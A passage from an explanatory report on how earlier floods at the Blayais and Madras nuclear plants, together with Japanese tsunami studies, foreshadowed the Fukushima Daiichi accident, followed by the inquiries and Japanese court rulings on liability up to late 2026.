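At least one specialist had disagreed with the official view. Arun Bapat, a seismologist on a committee that studied Kudankulam in 1987, told Outlook India that he had warned the department about tsunamis there and been ignored. In a 1999 paper, he and Tad Murty, a tsunami researcher in Canada, argued that even rare tsunamis mattered for the safety of coastal structures. These were only forecasts, and Bapat's warning concerned Kudankulam rather than Madras, but the events of December 2004 showed that a tsunami could disable a pump house on India's east coast.

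### What India planned to correct

AERB inspected the plant on 29 December and reviewed its safety two days later, before Unit 2 restarted. A more detailed review produced a long list of recommendations, which the IAEA later summarised. India was to install a tsunami warning system, strengthen the plant's defences against waves and revise its design requirements for coastal sites. The plant was to move some equipment, including the diesel-driven fire pumps, above the highest flood level. It was also to have mobile air-cooled generators and battery-powered instruments, so that staff would have some electricity and could still read the most important measurements if the main supplies failed. It also needed better communications, because the tsunami had badly damaged the telephone links.

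These measures addressed much more than the failures at Madras. The plant had not lost its electricity, but the reviewers still wanted generators that needed no seawater for cooling, so they had evidently considered what a higher wave would do.

It is harder to establish how quickly India carried them out. In August 2011, more than six years after the tsunami, an AERB committee set up because of Fukushima still recommended that Indian plants move the starter batteries of their diesel fire pumps higher, raise the vents of buried fuel tanks and consider portable power supplies. It also reported that new calculations, checked against data from the 2004 tsunami, would probably raise the estimated maximum flood at Kalpakkam and require changes to the Madras plant.

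### How much of a full loss of power and cooling occurred

In the worst case, a flood at a coastal plant causes a station blackout and the loss of the heat sink, and then disables whatever is still cooling the core. The table compares this sequence with what happened at Blayais and Madras.

| Stage | Blayais, Units 1 and 2 | Madras |
|---|---|---|
| Water passes the flood defences | Yes, and enters safety-related buildings | Yes, but only the pump house floods |
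| Grid power fails | Briefly, at Unit 2 | No |
| Diesel generators fail | No | No |
| Switchboards flood or fail | Some | No |
| Seawater or estuary cooling fails | Half the service water pumps at Unit 1 | All seawater pumps, the last one because of debris |
| Remaining cooling fails | No, emergency feedwater works | No, the last seawater pump and then fire water are available |

Blayais had the more serious electrical failures, and Madras came closer to losing its heat sink completely. Both plants kept their diesel generators, so neither had a station blackout. An engineer who studied both events would have seen most of the Fukushima Daiichi sequence, except the loss of the diesels and batteries.

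The type of reactor at Madras can also cool itself for some time without electric pumps, because hot coolant rises to the steam generators and cooler coolant sinks back. Staff then only need to keep the steam generators supplied with water, which they can do with diesel-driven pumps. This method worked during a 17-hour station blackout at India's Narora plant in 1993, after a fire in the turbine hall. But it depended on the fire water system, whose starter batteries AERB later wanted to protect from flooding.

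The plant's distance from the earthquake also helped. According to AERB, the faults that can send a tsunami to India are more than 800 kilometres from its coast, so an earthquake that causes one is very unlikely to damage an Indian plant or its power lines. Where the fault is close to shore, the earthquake can cut off grid power shortly before the tsunami arrives. Anyone applying the lesson of Madras to such a coast also had to plan for that loss of power.

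### How the lessons travelled

According to the IAEA, the French and Indian authorities reported both floods internationally. At a conference in Bulgaria in June 2002, the French specialists Vial, Rebour and colleagues presented *Generic results and conclusions of re-evaluating the flooding protection*, in which they used the Blayais flood to show that a single event could reduce safety at every reactor on a site. Within three years of the flood, an engineer in another country could learn far more about it than Chernobyl's staff had ever learned about the Leningrad accident.

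India was less open at first. The Department of Atomic Energy initially ruled out a full report on the tsunami, and outside experts complained to Outlook India that the law prevented them from checking the other nuclear facilities at Kalpakkam. But in February 2005, less than two months after the tsunami, Basu presented the sequence of pump failures and the water levels at an international workshop in Trieste, Italy.

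From 29 August to 2 September 2005, the IAEA, AERB and the company that runs India's nuclear plants held a workshop on flood hazards at Kalpakkam. Before the workshop, the IAEA's *Risks to Nuclear Reactors Scrutinized in Tsunami's Wake* (2005) quoted Akira Omoto, the agency's director of nuclear power, as saying that some of the world's many coastal plants "may need to take a renewed look at this external hazard". Although the same announcement gave Madras its rating of 0, the agency treated the event as a reason to re-examine other plants.

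The IAEA's *International Workshop on External Flooding Hazards at Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2005) lists 81 participants. Eric Vial was to describe the flooding of Blayais, and two of his colleagues were to explain how France calculated flood levels and what it had changed since 1999. A German specialist was to report on Germany's rules and experience.

Japan sent ten people, the largest foreign delegation, and the organisers expected them mainly to teach. The IAEA noted in its announcement that Japan had developed ways to evaluate and protect reactors against tsunamis and would "provide guidance and share its experiences". The Japanese papers covered computer simulations of tsunamis, the warning system and safety assessments at individual plants. Tadashi Annaka, from an engineering company in the Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) group, was to speak on estimating the probability of tsunamis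 of different heights. Toshiaki Sakai of TEPCO, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, was to explain how Japanese companies evaluated tsunamis at their plants.

A TEPCO engineer was therefore on the list for a meeting about both floods, five and a half years before Fukushima Daiichi flooded.

The IAEA also wanted to use the workshop to update its safety standards on flooding. Specialists discussed proposals for the update in Trieste in May 2006, according to the programme of ICTP's *Topical Consultancy on Tsunami Hazards, in Particular, and Coastal Flooding, in General* (2006). But these standards are not legally binding, and each country still had to decide whether to re-examine its existing plants.

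## What was known in Japan before March 2011

Within five months of the Kalpakkam workshop, Japanese regulators and power companies began to study what a flood like the one at Madras would do to their plants. By the end of 2008 TEPCO had also calculated two tsunamis that would disable equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, one high enough to flood the main buildings. The fullest chronology is in *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), a report by the Science Council of Japan, the national academy, on how Japanese nuclear plants had prepared for tsunamis.

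### The design tsunami

TEPCO built Units 1 to 4 on ground 10 metres above the local datum, which is about 0.7 metres below mean sea level. Units 5 and 6 stood 3 metres higher, and the seawater pumps stood on a terrace by the shore at 4 metres. The builders had cut down the natural ground, which was more than 15 metres high. The Science Council considers lowering the ground reasonable for the 1960s, because TEPCO expected a tsunami of about 3 metres and a pump cannot suck water up more than about 10 metres.

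Japanese plants followed the "dry site" principle, under which buildings needed no protection against water if the ground was higher than the highest expected tsunami. Protection against flooding therefore depended on the expected height, which TEPCO revised four times.

| Year | Design height | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Level observed nearby after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | Set the ground at 10 m |
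| 1994 | 3.5 m | The Chilean tsunami again, in a review after a 1993 tsunami in northern Japan | None |
| 1998 | 4.7–4.8 m | Earthquake models from a government study | None, because water would reach the base of the emergency seawater pumps but not their motors |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised pump motors and sealed some openings |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The same method with newer seabed and tide data | Sealed some pump motors at Units 5 and 6 |

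Under the civil engineers' method, an analyst first checks that a computer model can reproduce past tsunamis that left reliable traces. The analyst then simulates an earthquake in each zone where one seems possible, varying its position and other features within reasonable limits. Finally, the analyst takes the highest resulting wave at the plant and adds the tide. After the disaster, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2011) described the method as starting from the largest reliably known earthquakes and allowing for uncertainty about their source.

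The calculated waves were on average about twice as high as the recorded traces. In January 2001 the society's tsunami panel discussed whether to multiply the calculated heights by a further safety factor. One participant asked about tsunamis higher than the calculated maximum. The panel chose a factor of 1.0, which kept the heights the same, but its chairman left open the possibility of revising it later.

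The method was cautious wherever the panel had assumed an earthquake, but the panel's maps showed no earthquakes along the Japan Trench off Fukushima. TEPCO based its 5.7-metre estimate on a repeat of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake from 1938, according to *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021), a commentary by a former nuclear researcher.

TEPCO also knew that the emergency seawater pumps had little margin. In 2000, at the government's request, it reported that the pumps would stop if the water reached 6 metres and that a tsunami twice the calculated height would reach about 10 metres. The 6-metre limit was 30 centimetres above the design height TEPCO adopted two years later.

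### The seawater leak of 1991

On 30 October 1991, Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi was running at full power when an operator on patrol found water welling up from a leaking seawater pipe. The crew shut the reactor down 35 minutes later. The water had already flooded an emergency diesel generator and part of its engine. Units 1 and 2 shared that diesel, so the leak weakened the emergency power supply of both reactors.

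TEPCO later installed an air-cooled diesel for Unit 2, which ended the sharing, but it left most of the plant's diesels in basements. Yukiteru Naka, a former General Electric engineer who had worked on three of the plant's reactors, told The Japan Times (2011) that he and many colleagues had wondered since at least the mid-1980s why the diesels and batteries were still in the basements of the turbine buildings. He was recalling this after the disaster, but the leak showed that the concern was sound.

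Also in 1991, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission appointed a working group on station blackouts. The group reported in 1993 that a long blackout would damage the core, but that the rules didn't need to change because Japan's grid and emergency supplies were so reliable. This reasoning assumed that nothing would disable the grid and the diesel generators at the same time. The design guideline continued to let companies disregard long blackouts, and according to Miyasaka, a "short" one meant at least 30 minutes.

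### How Madras led to the 2006 flooding study

News of the foreign floods spread unevenly in Japan. In *Lessons unlearned in Japan before 2011* (2015), Megumi Sugimoto recalled hearing nothing about the Madras plant, although she was working at the Japanese embassy in Indonesia at the time. Miyasaka found that the journals of Japan's nuclear societies rarely mentioned Madras or Blayais.

In January 2006 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) and its technical support organisation, JNES, set up a study group on flooding, which the power companies attended as observers. TEPCO's *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012) gives two reasons for the group: American plants had proved vulnerable to internal flooding, and seawater had flooded the pumps at the Madras plant.

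The flooding study group chose reactors at five plants, including Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi, and assumed that water stood 1 metre above the ground for an unlimited time. TEPCO attached the group's results, dated 2 August 2006, to the Japanese version of its account, *溢水勉強会とそれを踏まえた対応状況等について* (2012).

If the sea reached 10 metres, water would not enter Unit 5's buildings, but it would stop the emergency seawater pumps, and the unit would lose its diesels and emergency core cooling. At 14 metres, water would enter through the equipment entrance of the turbine building and the entrance of the adjacent service building. It would also disable the power supply equipment, and the steam-driven pump meant for blackouts would fail. Onagawa Unit 2 and Hamaoka Unit 4 would lose the same systems if water rose 1 metre above their sites.

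Unit 5 stood on higher ground than Units 1 to 4, where the same assumption would have meant a sea level of only 11 metres.

TEPCO later played down the study. Its 2012 notice *平成１８年に保安院から津波による全電源喪失のリスクを伝えられ、必要な対策をとらなかったという事実はありません* denies that the regulator had warned the company of a total power loss and that the company had failed to act. TEPCO said that equipment would obviously fail if water were assumed to reach places not designed for it, and that the study group had not considered how likely such a tsunami was.

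Both points are correct, but the study also showed that only a metre of water would disable every normal and emergency means of cooling the core. That is a strong reason to find out how likely such a flood is.

### Who learned of the results

In October 2006 NISA told the companies orally that it accepted the civil engineers' method, but warned that a higher tsunami could stop low-lying seawater pumps and lead to core damage. It wanted the companies to consider specific measures for plants with little margin, and it asked the industry federation to inform the companies' top managers.

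TEPCO says the message reached the general manager of its nuclear division and that NISA did not mention flooded buildings. NISA officials said in 2012 that both the agency and TEPCO had known of the danger by 2006, according to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012). But the agency had not confirmed whether the companies passed the finding on internally. If TEPCO's account is right, the message that reached senior management did not include the study's worst result, a flood inside the buildings.

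The federation replied in April 2007. According to the Science Council, TEPCO intended to waterproof its seawater pumps and take measures for the buildings, but TEPCO's notice specifies only work on the pump motors. The company also reasoned that if the pumps failed, its air-cooled diesels would still supply electricity as long as the water stayed below the level of the buildings.

NISA's concern about small margins also drew attention away from Fukushima. On paper, the ground at Units 1 to 4 was 4.3 metres above the design tsunami, compared with only 1.2 metres at Onagawa, so a regulator ranking plants by this margin would have worried about Onagawa first.

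### The Blayais flood as a Japanese precursor

In April 2007, JNES published a precursor analysis of 16 events. Its analysts scored them much as the NRC does, but as if each had happened at a Japanese reactor. For Blayais, they assumed a flooded basement and a grid failure lasting 8 to 24 hours.

| Reactor type | Where it was in use | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Early boiling water reactor (BWR-3) | Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
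| Later boiling water reactor (BWR-4) | Fukushima Daiichi Units 2 to 5 | 3.5 × 10⁻² |
| Pressurized water reactor, three coolant loops | The type at Blayais | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each of the other 15 events scored below 10⁻⁸. The result for Units 2 to 5 was about 1 in 29, which is 35 times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor. It was also roughly 450 times the figure for a reactor like those at Blayais, so the mild outcome in France gave the owner of a boiling water reactor little reason to feel reassured.

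These probabilities are conditional on a flood and do not measure how often one might occur. But the analysts had identified the right event and recommended watertight doors and similar barriers, which were affordable. According to the Science Council, NISA and TEPCO both understood what a flood would do, but they continued to rely on the site staying dry and did not protect the buildings.

### The earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

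On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck about 9 kilometres from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant on Japan's west coast. Ground acceleration reached 680 gal (centimetres per second squared), about 2.5 times the design value of 273. The four reactors that were running or starting up shut down automatically, and the staff cooled them safely.

Other parts of the plant did worse, according to the IAEA. A transformer burned for about two hours. Water from a broken fire-protection pipe seeped into a basement at Unit 1 and reached a depth of 48 centimetres, although the basement held no important safety equipment. The door of the emergency response office jammed, so staff temporarily could not reach the direct telephone lines to the local government and fire department. Several roads outside the plant collapsed.

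The earthquake foreshadowed only a few of the difficulties at Fukushima, because the plant it struck kept its cooling. But it showed TEPCO that a natural event could far exceed an officially approved design value. The company and the regulator applied this lesson mainly to earthquakes, and the IAEA credits the resulting improvements with making Japanese plants more resilient in 2011.

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guideline to require protection against tsunamis that were extremely rare but possible. NISA ordered the companies to recheck their plants, but it put earthquakes first. TEPCO's interim report of March 2008 left tsunamis for the final report, which TEPCO had not submitted by March 2011.

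### The 2002 earthquake evaluation

The forecasts began in July 2002, when the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded in a document that a "tsunami earthquake" of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, including off Fukushima. In such an earthquake the fault slips unusually slowly, so people may feel little shaking before a very large wave arrives.

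The headquarters counted three of them in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, according to court papers published by Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2026). If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is:

P = 1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 0.20

If each earthquake ruptures about a quarter of the zone, any particular stretch has a 5 or 6 per cent chance of rupturing in 30 years, or about once in 530 years. By comparison, French plants had to withstand a storm surge expected once in a thousand years.

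No known tsunami earthquake had occurred off Fukushima, and the evidence for the three on the list was uneven. On 8 August 2002 a researcher wrote to the chairman of the headquarters' earthquake committee that the 1611 earthquake might have been a different kind. He wanted the committee to state that this evaluation was far less certain than its earlier ones, and to acknowledge what was unknown. Two weeks later the chairman defended the classification but acknowledged the uncertainty and promised to consider how to express it, according to other court papers from MEXT (2026).

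The evaluation also lacked a fault model for the sea off Fukushima, which engineers needed to calculate the size of a tsunami there. Partly for this reason, the government's Central Disaster Prevention Council left the scenario out of its planning in January 2006. The Science Council of Japan argues in a presentation that tsunami research was not mature enough to anticipate the 2011 earthquake. It notes that the headquarters repeated its general wording in the 2011 edition and did not publish a method for modelling such tsunamis until 2017.

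In *予測されたにもかかわらず,被害想定から外された巨大津波* (2017), the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki defends the forecast and describes how planners came to exclude it. He was defending his own work, since he had led the group that produced the forecast. His best evidence is that TEPCO later used it to calculate a wave about as high as the 2011 tsunami. The match in height is impressive but was partly luck, because later studies found that the tsunami combined two types of earthquake. The forecast was right that a great tsunami could start off Fukushima but wrong about the size of the earthquake.

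### The tsunami of 869

Geologists were meanwhile studying evidence of the Jogan tsunami of 869, which killed about 1,000 people, according to a Japanese chronicle. In 1986 a researcher reported tsunami deposits on the Sendai plain, north of Fukushima, and in 2001 others reported Jogan deposits about 50 kilometres north of the plant. By May 2008 a government-funded team had found signs of five large tsunamis at Namie, the next town up the coast from the plant.

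In late 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper with a fault model of the Jogan earthquake. Using the model, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima plants could reach 8.9 to 9.2 metres. This was below the ground at Units 1 to 4, which was 10 metres above sea level, but high enough to disable the emergency seawater pumps. The model was still provisional, and Satake and his colleagues wrote that they needed data from more tsunami deposits to settle it.

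At a meeting of NISA's expert group in June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO's interim report did not mention the Jogan tsunami. According to Miyasaka, TEPCO replied that there was little sign of damage and that it regarded the event as a subject for research. NISA said the final report would cover it. In September TEPCO gave NISA the new wave heights, but the official in charge saw no urgency and did not take the matter further.

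TEPCO also looked for tsunami deposits, and by March 2010 it had found them about 10 kilometres north of the plant but none to the south. Later that year, other researchers estimated that tsunamis like the one in 869, more than 1,100 years earlier, recurred every 450 to 800 years.

### The 15.7-metre calculation

TEPCO had obtained a higher figure a few months before it received Satake's draft. In spring 2008 its engineers moved the fault model of the 1896 earthquake south along the trench to the sea off Fukushima, as the 2002 evaluation implied they could.

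| Place at Fukushima Daiichi | Calculated in 2008 | Observed in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Seafront at Unit 2 | 9.3 m | 14–15 m |
| Seafront at Unit 5 | 10.2 m | About 14 m |
| Around Unit 4's reactor building | 12.6 m | 14–15 m |
| South end of the site | 15.7 m | 16–17 m |

The 15.7 metres was how high the water would run up the land at the south end. In front of the reactors, the calculated wave stayed just below ground level. The water would have come around from the south and stood 2.6 metres deep at Unit 4. In 2011 it also came straight over the seafront.

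The flooding study had shown that 1 metre of water would disable Unit 5. TEPCO now had a calculation that a tsunami could put more than 2 metres of water at Unit 4. Each result was easier to dismiss on its own, because the flooding study had not identified a plausible tsunami and the tsunami calculation did not cover which equipment would fail.

Engineers presented the calculation in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, according to *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*, a news article. At a meeting on 31 July they reported that a sea defence would cost tens of billions of yen and take four years to build. TEPCO decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers which earthquake it should assume. According to the article, TEPCO made the request in October 2008 and then informed Ichiro Takekuro, an executive vice president.

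The Science Council dates the request to June 2009. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) may explain the difference, because it lists one request in 2008 and another, about the Jogan tsunami, in 2009.

Shimazaki reports that TEPCO later explained the figure as only a trial calculation based on an unreasonable assumption. The engineers had indeed used a fault from elsewhere, because nobody had a model for the sea off Fukushima. Asking specialists for a better model was sensible, but the society was not due to answer until October 2012, and a four-year project begun then would have lasted until late 2016. Meanwhile, the plant continued to run without interim protection for its buildings.

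The Carnegie Endowment (2012) was slightly too harsh in writing that TEPCO had not followed up the simulations. From August 2010 a TEPCO working group discussed breakwaters, raised equipment and watertight buildings, and in December it planned to begin work by October 2012. The group was still discussing technical obstacles when TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Yuri Kageyama (2012) reports in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* that officials from the regulator and the company were discussing a worst-case tsunami four days before the tsunami struck.

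### Where preparation worked

Other preparations made a large difference on 11 March, though only one of the three main examples resulted from an event at a nuclear plant.

Tohoku Electric began building the Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, in 1979. A survey of historical records had suggested a tsunami of only 2 to 3 metres, but management chose to build at 14.8 metres. By 2002 the calculated tsunami height had risen to 13.6 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 metres, and the earthquake had lowered the land by about a metre, which left a margin of roughly 0.8 metres. The plant was high enough because the company had allowed a large margin over an estimate that later proved far too low, not because it had acted on a precursor event or a precise forecast.

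At Tokai Daini, about 110 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, the seawater pumps were 4.2 metres above the local datum. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture drew up tsunami maps for civil defence. The prefecture's nuclear safety division noticed that the expected water level at the plant, about 6.6 metres, was higher than the design value of 5.8 metres, and told the owner, Japan Atomic Power. The company decided to raise the walls around the pumps to 7 metres.

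The 2011 tsunami reached 6.2 metres there, above the old design value but 0.8 metres below the top of the new walls. The earthquake had cut off the grid, so the plant depended on its diesel generators. Workers had finished work on the southern pump room but not the northern one. Water got into the northern room and stopped a pump that cooled one of the three generators, but the other two kept running.

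Tokai Daini's owner was therefore responding to a forecast. TEPCO made the same comparison for Fukushima Daiichi. Fukushima prefecture's estimate was about 5 metres, and Ibaraki's scenario gave 4.7 metres at the plant. Both were below the plant's design height of 5.7 metres, so TEPCO changed nothing. The procedure worked at Tokai Daini but failed at Fukushima Daiichi because the civil defence planners had not assumed a great earthquake off Fukushima.

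The earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was the precursor that did lead to a correction. After the door jammed there, TEPCO built emergency centres on foundations that isolate them from shaking, and the one at Fukushima Daiichi opened in July 2010. Eight months later the plant's managers directed the accident response from its second floor, linked to Tokyo by video, as the government inquiry describes in the Cabinet Secretariat's *東京電力福島第一原子力発電所における事故対処*. Without the building, the staff would have had no comparable place to work from.

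### 11 March 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. The three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The shaking damaged insulators and other equipment on the power lines, and the plant lost all outside power. The diesel generators started within about a minute, and the normal removal of decay heat continued.

The first tsunami wave arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake, and a much larger one followed. According to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, the water stood 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the main buildings. It destroyed the seawater pumps on the shore, so the diesel generators that depended on seawater stopped. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan describes how the water also broke through shutters into the buildings and flooded the power panels, which made it much harder to restore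 electricity.

Within minutes Units 1 to 5 had lost all alternating current. Units 1, 2 and 4 soon lost their batteries or the panels that distributed battery power, while Unit 3 kept its battery power for longer. There was some dispute over whether the earthquake had already disabled part of Unit 1's emergency supply. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator, the NRA, compared the timing of the electrical failures with the water's arrival and concluded that flooding was the cause.

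The table matches these failures with the earlier events.

| Failure on 11 March | Earlier event that had shown it |
|---|---|
| Loss of the grid | Blayais, 1999, at two units for less than an hour |
| Loss of seawater pumps | Madras, 2004, all of them; Blayais, half of one unit's |
| Flooding of a diesel generator | Fukushima Daiichi, 1991, one diesel |
| Flooding of electrical panels | Blayais, 1999, some switchboards |
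| Loss of batteries and direct current | None of these |
| Damage to several units at once | Blayais, 1999, two units, with cooling still available |

None of these events had involved a loss of batteries, which made the accident much harder to manage because operators could no longer read most instruments in the control rooms of Units 1 and 2 or operate many valves remotely. But specialists had noticed some of the risk. Naka's colleagues had questioned the position of the batteries, and the 2006 study had concluded that deep enough water would stop the steam-driven pump, whose controls need direct current.

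No earlier flood had caused all these failures at once, or for as long. The damaged units at Fukushima Daiichi had no grid power for more than a week.

The air-cooled diesel generators that TEPCO had relied on in 2006 performed much as it had expected. Those serving Units 2 and 4 survived the tsunami, but they were useless because the water rose above the buildings' ground level and flooded their switchgear. The generator at Unit 6 was on higher ground, and its electrical panels and cooling still worked. It supplied power to Units 5 and 6, and neither melted down.

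## Inquiries and court rulings on whether Fukushima could have been prevented

The survival of Units 5 and 6 suggests that fairly modest precautions might have saved the other reactors, and most investigators agreed. But the Japanese court rulings that now stand hold neither the state nor any TEPCO executive liable.

Acton and Hibbs published an independent analysis, *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, for the Carnegie Endowment in March 2012. NAIIC, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, interviewed 1,167 people and reported that July. A separate committee set up by the cabinet interviewed 772 people and finished later the same month (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, 2012). The IAEA Director General's report followed in 2015, with contributions from about 180 experts in 42 countries.

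### What people could have foreseen

NAIIC was the bluntest, calling the accident "manmade" and all its direct causes foreseeable. It relied partly on the 2006 flooding study, from which both TEPCO and the regulator had learned that water on the site could cut off all power. The study is good evidence that they knew what a flood would do, but weak evidence that they should have expected one.

The Investigation Committee distinguished two meanings of "beyond assumptions", the phrase officials used about the tsunami. An event can be beyond assumptions because even the best science could not have predicted it, or because people knew it could happen but judged it unlikely and planned only up to a limit set with costs in mind. The committee put the 2011 tsunami in the second group. It accepted that the government's decisions had been "reasonable to a certain extent" by the logic of public administration,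 but it thought TEPCO had lacked urgency and imagination about large tsunamis.

According to the IAEA, Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes at least that strong had struck similar zones elsewhere in recent decades. But TEPCO's trial calculation, based on a smaller earthquake, had given flood levels close to those of 2011. Planners could therefore have foreseen roughly that level of flooding without expecting a magnitude 9 earthquake. The agency mainly criticized TEPCO for taking no extra precautions while it studied the result.

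Acton and Hibbs were more cautious than their title, writing that with better practice TEPCO "might" have predicted the scale of the disaster and deliberately avoiding "would". They also cited a catalogue of tsunamis in and around Japan since 1498, in which twelve exceeded 10 metres and six exceeded 20. That is about one tsunami above 10 metres every 43 years across the whole region, so the catalogue is weak evidence about any one stretch of coast.

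The investigators also disagreed about the staff's actions after the wave. The government's committee compared the staff unfavourably with those at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's neighbouring plant, who generally tested a replacement water supply before switching to it. At Daiichi's Unit 3, the staff shut down a cooling pump without a replacement ready, and the reactor got no water for more than six hours. Acton and Hibbs considered it unfair to place much blame on people working in the dark without instruments. They are clearly right about Unit 1, where fuel damage began three or four hours after the earthquake. The committee has a better case on Unit 3, where the staff had more than a day and a half. But Daini's staff had an easier job because their plant had kept some outside power.

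### Dependence on the industry and neglect of foreign experience

NAIIC concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators. One of its examples was the 1993 decision not to tighten the rules on station blackouts. The Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the companies themselves to write up why Japan did not need to consider long blackouts.

NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its senior officials could move on to well-paid jobs at the companies it regulated. Industry specialists also went to work for JNES, NISA's technical support organisation. Acton and Hibbs thought this less well-known practice mattered too, because specialists on loan might hesitate to criticise their employers. A senior NISA official told the two analysts that the agency had neither "commissioned nor reviewed" computer studies of how far a tsunami would run up at Fukushima Daiichi.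 In February 2011 NISA allowed Unit 1 to run for another ten years after a review that concentrated on ageing equipment and did not reconsider the tsunami hazard.

The Investigation Committee put more weight on a shortage of staff. NISA knew that it should revise Japan's rules to reflect IAEA standards but mostly failed to do so, and domestic paperwork left it little time for foreign contacts. The IAEA's report was milder still. It noted that it was unclear which Japanese body could issue binding orders, and it recommended an independent regulator but did not mention regulatory capture. Japan had helped to pay for the report and supplied much of the data, which may have softened the wording. Outsiders can find it hard to tell an understaffed regulator from a captured one, since both rely on the companies' calculations.

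The IAEA found that Japanese rules had not taken adequate account of earlier floods at nuclear plants abroad. Acton and Hibbs argued that Japan had fallen behind practices already in use elsewhere. France's improvements after the Blayais flood cost 110 million euros for 19 sites, or about 6 million per site. Taiwan's Chinshan plant, with essentially the same design as Fukushima's Units 2 and 3, stood only 2 metres higher above the sea, but it had emergency gas turbines at 22 metres and water reservoirs at 62 metres.

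Their own evidence also shows that foreign practice was patchy. Germany did not require plants to have a second heat sink, and no French reactor in operation had one. Some European specialists thought Fukushima Daiichi would probably have met the American rule on station blackouts. Few plants anywhere had all the listed protections, so it is unfair to portray Japan alone as lagging. Still, the examples show that companies could build and afford such protection before 2011.

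### What each court had to decide

Three groups of cases tested who was legally responsible.

| Case | Legal question | What the accusing side had to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuees against the state | Did the minister break the law by not ordering TEPCO to protect the plant? | To a high probability, that the inaction was extremely unreasonable and caused the accident | Supreme Court, June 2022: state not liable |
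| Shareholders against former executives | Did the executives breach their duty of care to TEPCO? | To a high probability, that a breach caused the company's losses | District Court, July 2022: 13.3 trillion yen; High Court, June 2025: nothing |
| Criminal case against three former executives | Did their negligence cause deaths and injuries? | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Acquitted in 2019; acquittals final in March 2025 |

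Japan's civil standard of proof, "high probability", is stricter than the American or English one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

The Supreme Court rejected the evacuees' claims against the state by three votes to one on 17 June 2022. The ruling covered four suits with about 3,700 plaintiffs. High courts had found the state liable in three of them. The majority did not rule on whether the government should have foreseen the tsunami. It reasoned that if the minister had ordered protection, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami in the 2008 estimate. Because the real tsunami was much larger and came from a wider range of directions, the majority concluded that the site would probably have flooded anyway. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the 2002 evaluation was enough to justify an order, and that TEPCO could have made its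 buildings watertight in addition to building a wall.

Less than a month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. Johnston (2022), in *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*, describes this as the first ruling that made former TEPCO management liable for compensation. The judges considered the 2002 evaluation credible. They objected to leaving the plant unprotected while TEPCO awaited a second opinion from the civil engineers' society, but not to the request for that opinion. They also found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and important equipment rooms watertight in about two years.

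The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025. It held that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake, as quoted in the Taipei Times (2025). The long-term tsunami forecasts were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), an Associated Press story. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

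The criminal case concerned the deaths of 44 people, many of them hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. Public prosecutors had twice declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel overruled them, and court-appointed lawyers prosecuted the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The lawyers argued that the three should have stopped the reactors until the plant was protected. In 2019 the District Court ruled that the executives had not known enough to be obliged to shut the plant down.

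The High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* points out that this result was at odds with the shareholders' victory six months before. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. Katsumata's death had ended the case against him, according to *News Watch*, a bulletin from the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The justices held that the 2002 evaluation was not information that would make the executives recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres.

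### The position in late 2026

TEPCO itself must still pay, because a 1961 law requires the owner of a Japanese nuclear plant to compensate victims whether or not it was negligent. Evacuees can therefore win against the company without proving that anyone should have foreseen the tsunami. In August 2026 one group of evacuees settled with TEPCO, according to the Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). On 16 October the Sendai High Court ruled that TEPCO must again pay compensation, in a suit involving residents of the Tsushima district of Namie, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). More than 22,600 people were still evacuees in May 2026.

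These payments do not change the rulings in favour of the state and the executives. Only the shareholders' appeal could still lead to a different verdict on the executives, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided it by early December 2026.

### Whether the 2002 evaluation required action

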